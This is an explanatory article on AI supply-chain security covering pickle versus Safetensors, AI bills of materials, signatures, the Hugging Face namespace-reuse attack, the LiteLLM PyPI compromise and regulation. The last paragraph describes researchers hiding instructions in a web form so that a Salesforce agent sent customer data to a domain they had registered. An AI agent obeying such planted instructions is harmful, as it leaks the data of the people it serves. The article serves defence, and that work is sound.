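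Checkmarx recommends relying only on secure formats such as Safetensors, and doubts that allowlists can be both safe and flexible enough for pickle. When Protect AI announced ModelScan, it similarly told users to adopt formats that store no code if they could, and offered the scanner because they could not always do so. None of the five recommendations in Kelley's August 2024 article, her fullest account of the problem, mentions file formats. The omission is notable because changing the format removes the main route for the attack she warns about.

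Switching from pickle to Safetensors is often easy. By March 2025, people were downloading repositories that offered both formats 1.7 billion times a month, and pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. If the insurer's model came in both formats, the engineer could have chosen the Safetensors file. If it came only as a pickle, the engineer could have scanned it, then opened it with PyTorch's restricted loader on a machine with no passwords or customer data.

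Developers who adapt a model sometimes add a pickle file. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as Safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found modified versions with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. The engineer would need to avoid loading that file too. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a hostile program elsewhere in the repository, like the one in the fake OpenAI release, or against a backdoor in the weights.

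## Listing the parts of an AI system and tracing their origin

Scanning protects a company only from the files it knows about. In August 2024, Kelley proposed an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) that "inventories and tracks all elements used in building AI systems". She wanted software to generate the list automatically, so that a company could see what its AI systems contained at any moment and check those parts for known weaknesses.

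### What belongs on the list

The proposal extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a formal list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a code library, a company with SBOMs can search them to see which of its products contain that library.

Others applied this to AI before Kelley. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to Friedman and Leiserson's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) shows that the Army was asking companies for ideas on such tools by February 2024.

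Kelley writes "all elements", but her examples are tools, open-source libraries, pre-trained models and code dependencies. She doesn't mention datasets, which is odd given her 2023 advice to ask where data came from. The omission matters because, if a public dataset turns out to contain poisoned records, a company needs to know which of its models were trained on it.

A more complete format already existed. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main SBOM formats, and SPDX 3.0 added models and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2026) reports that the working group considered 103 possible fields and adopted 36. (It lists 20 for models and 18 for datasets, a total of 38, so two may count towards both.) The model fields cover topics such as training and known limitations. The dataset fields cover where the data came from, how it was collected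 and cleaned, and whether it includes sensitive personal information. Only 11 fields are compulsory, because practitioners objected to early drafts that required everything.

Kelley's hope for automatic lists is only partly realistic so far. When a multinational software company tried the SPDX format in 2024, automated tools could fill in 40% of the fields for models from outside the company. Somebody has to research the other fields or leave them blank, and often the information isn't available. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite research showing that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lack a complete model card, the page that describes a model.

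### An AI-BOM for a fraud detector

The Help Net Security article uses a fraud-detection model as its example of a system that a company should document before release. Suppose the insurer builds one to flag suspicious claims. It adapts a model from Hugging Face and adds a tool that uses a language model to write a short note on each flagged claim. A shortened, invented AI-BOM might look like this:

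| Component | Type | Version | Obtained from | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claims-fraud | Model | 2.1, with hash | Built in-house | Adapted from risk-base |
| risk-base | Pre-trained model | Exact revision, with hash | Hugging Face | Training data unknown |
| past-claims | Dataset | Copy of 1 March 2026, with hash | Claims database | The insurer's own customers |
| fraud-labels | Dataset | 4.0, with hash | Public website | Original collector unknown |
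| PyTorch | Code library | 2.6 | PyPI | PyTorch project |
| LiteLLM | Code library | 1.82.7 | PyPI | Came with the note-writing tool |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. PyPI is the public site from which Python programmers install code libraries. A real list would be much longer, and most of it would be libraries.

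With this list, the insurer can find out whether it uses a particular version of PyTorch. If fraud-labels is found to be full of errors, the insurer knows that claims-fraud may need retraining. It can also compare hashes to check that the model on its server is the one on the list. The "unknown" entry is useful too, because the security team can see from it that nobody can vouch for the data behind risk-base. Friedman and Leiserson call such entries "known unknowns" and want suppliers to record them.

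The insurer can't tell from the list whether risk-base contains a backdoor, whether the fraud labels are accurate, or what the system did with yesterday's claims. It would still need to scan risk-base for hostile code.

### Names, hashes and signatures

Most of the table is an inventory of the system's parts. The last two columns record provenance, meaning where each part came from. Both depend on someone entering the right information, and a model's name is particularly weak evidence.

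Programs usually fetch a Hugging Face model by the name of the account and the name of the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that once an owner deletes an account, anybody can register its name. They work for Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which by then owned Protect AI. The most deceptive version of the attack works as follows:

1. A company moves its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep working.
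2. The company deletes the old account.
3. An attacker registers the old account name and uploads a hostile model under the old model name.
4. The redirect stops, and programs that use the old name download the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms still offered to customers. On each platform, their replacement model opened a reverse shell when they deployed it. At Google, they gained access to an isolated environment with limited reach. They reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose original account has disappeared. They also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects.

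An AI-BOM that recorded only the name would look just as correct after the swap as before. With a hash, the insurer could see that the file had changed, but not who had made the original. A digital signature can add that information. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

In a 2025 article for Help Net Security, Kelley advised companies to sign a model before release "to guarantee its integrity". This is good advice, but "guarantee" is too strong. A signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed. If risk-base contained a backdoor, claims-fraud could inherit it, and the insurer would then sign a model with a backdoor in it.

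Before using a downloaded model, the insurer needs to check the publisher's signature, if there is one. The article doesn't discuss this, but *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, says a company should verify every pre-trained model, dataset and piece of software that goes into training. It also recommends signing the intermediate versions that a training run saves and checking those signatures before training continues. Otherwise, an employee with access to the storage could replace a saved version with a tampered copy.

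### SolarWinds, MOVEit and LiteLLM

Kelley warned in August 2024 that poor visibility could lead to an AI-related "SolarWinds-MOVEit-type" incident. Those were two very different attacks.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders broke into the company's systems and inserted malicious code into its network-management program while the company was building an update. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it out, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. In the MOVEit attack of 2023, a criminal group stole data from more than 2,000 organisations by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, without tampering with the product itself.

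In either case, a component list would have helped a company find out quickly whether it was exposed, but would not have kept the attackers out. Checking the signature would not have protected SolarWinds customers either, because SolarWinds itself had signed the malicious update.

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 is closer to SolarWinds. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used while preparing its releases. The malicious code searched each victim's machine for passwords, cloud-service keys and other credentials, and sent them to the attackers.

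PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files. LiteLLM says the files were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period is more plausible, since 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, compared with the library's usual rate of about 1,700. The number of victims is unknown, and the download count overstates it because automated systems often install the same library repeatedly.

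No model file was involved, so a model scanner would have found nothing. The insurer's AI-BOM would have been more useful. OSV's public advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), lists the two bad versions. The security team could have searched the AI-BOM for them, found 1.82.7, and known which system to isolate and which passwords to change. An AI-BOM is especially helpful with a library like LiteLLM, which can be installed as part of another tool without the engineer choosing it.

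The help would have come late, though, because OSV published the advisory more than five hours after the attackers uploaded the first files. By then the malware could already have sent the passwords. The list would also have needed to be current. One from the previous day would have shown version 1.82.6, which was safe, even if the insurer's software had since installed 1.82.7 automatically. And a list of what runs on the company's servers might leave out software on an engineer's laptop.

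PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. The alternative is a lock file, a component list that records the exact version and hash of each library. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match. People who ran LiteLLM's official packaged server were safe because that package fixed the version of each library in advance.

PyPI also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release. Three days would have been long enough here, but waiting can delay urgent security fixes unless the company exempts them.

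A check on origin might also have exposed the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers appear to have bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded their files directly. PyPI lets a project attach a record to each release showing which process published it, so users can notice when the record is missing. LiteLLM adopted this system only after the attack. This check would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, in which the attackers' code went through the normal release process.

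Kelley's warning has partly come true. Attackers turned a trusted AI component against its users, but nobody has shown that the damage came close to that of SolarWinds or MOVEit. The component was also an ordinary code library, which a conventional SBOM would have listed just as well.

### Incomplete lists and reluctant suppliers

An AI-BOM may be wrong, because a supplier can forget a component or lie about one. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) aims to make false entries harder. It proposes signing a record for each dataset, piece of training code, set of weights and configuration, and linking each record to the ones it came from. Someone who doubts the insurer's fraud detector could follow the links from the finished model back to the exact version of the past-claims dataset used to train it. If anyone had changed that dataset after the insurer signed its record, its hash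 would no longer match the one in the record.

Safronov and colleagues argue that SPDX and CycloneDX lack this chain of signed links. They also say SPDX has no proper way to describe a dataset's origin, which seems to conflict with the dataset fields in SPDX 3.0. They compared the formats' features but did not test whether TAIBOM catches attacks that the other formats miss.

Signing a statement also does not make it true. Safronov and colleagues say that "trusted" does not mean "secure", because the system depends on data providers being honest and signing keys not being stolen. If the fraud labels were poisoned before anyone signed them, every later check would still pass. They also have not worked out how to withdraw trust from everything built on a component that later proves to be bad.

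Suppliers also have little reason to disclose much. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used models will often have the largest gaps. They propose putting pressure on suppliers through contracts. A large customer could require a supplier to keep records of its components and answer questions about them, such as whether a model's training data came from a country with strict privacy laws. The supplier could answer without publishing the whole dataset. Like the audit reports Kelley recommends, this works only with a supplier that has signed a contract.

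A list of parts does not stop attacks. Even Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, concedes with Leiserson that the data in an AI-BOM does little by itself for customers' security. They say its value is in helping people respond quickly to new information. The LiteLLM case supports that claim, because a company that had to search every machine by hand would have left stolen passwords in use for longer than one with a list.

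### What the law requires

AI-BOMs remain largely voluntary. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of "minimum elements" for an AI-BOM but described them as "not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson count 48 of them and object that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. They also think some entries, such as "security controls", are too vague for different companies to fill in consistently.

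The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation that covers software components, training data and data provenance, though Friedman and Leiserson note that it doesn't require an AI-BOM as such. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a June summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the Act's parallel duties as binding only once they take effect. An AI-BOM could cover some of the paperwork. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX 3.0 could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the Act's registration and testing rules require.

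Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require an SBOM for most products that contain software. Its main duties are scheduled to apply from December 2027. The SBOM must list at least the components that a product uses directly, so it could omit a library like LiteLLM when the product includes it only as part of another tool.

In the United States, Friedman and Leiserson were still proposing wording for a future requirement in June 2026. Their draft would give officials 540 days to decide what an AI-BOM must contain and then add the requirement to government contracts.

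### Agents and continuous monitoring

Kelley's 2024 proposal assumed that a snapshot would be useful, but by 2026 she was putting more emphasis on continuous monitoring. She told Curiouser & Curiouser that in the 1990s a security team might face an occasional new web feature or application and could stop to discuss each one. Now, she said, employees with no programming background create AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, and something new appears "literally every day". She thinks this makes a single approval gate "pretty difficult", so companies need visibility and continuous monitoring.

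Kelley wants security teams to know who is adopting which AI tools and which MCP servers they install. An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to a tool or data source, such as a calendar or an insurer's claims database. A newly installed server may let an agent do things that couldn't be predicted from a list of the system's parts made the day before.

This view suits Noma's business, but Friedman and Leiserson make a similar point. They say an AI-BOM cannot fully capture what an agent is doing at a given moment. An agent can start up, borrow a user's permissions, call several outside services and disappear when it finishes. The SPDX group is adding fields for an agent's identity and abilities in version 3.1, which will improve the list but not solve that problem.

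Kelley still recommends checks before launch. In the same interview, she advises CISOs to work through a specific project with its owner, find out what an attacker could do with it, and agree on a date for fixing the worst problems. Companies can also automate some checks. A lock file or a three-day wait applies to every installation without a meeting, however many agents employees create that day.

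One of her examples shows why a list of parts is not enough for agents. Noma's researchers hid instructions in a web form, and an agent working with Salesforce's customer database followed them, sending customer data to a website on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. Salesforce no longer owned that address, and a Noma researcher had registered it, much as an attacker might take over an abandoned Hugging Face account. An AI-BOM would have listed the same components before and after Noma registered the address. Monitoring might have caught the data leaving, but only if it covered traffic to trusted addresses.
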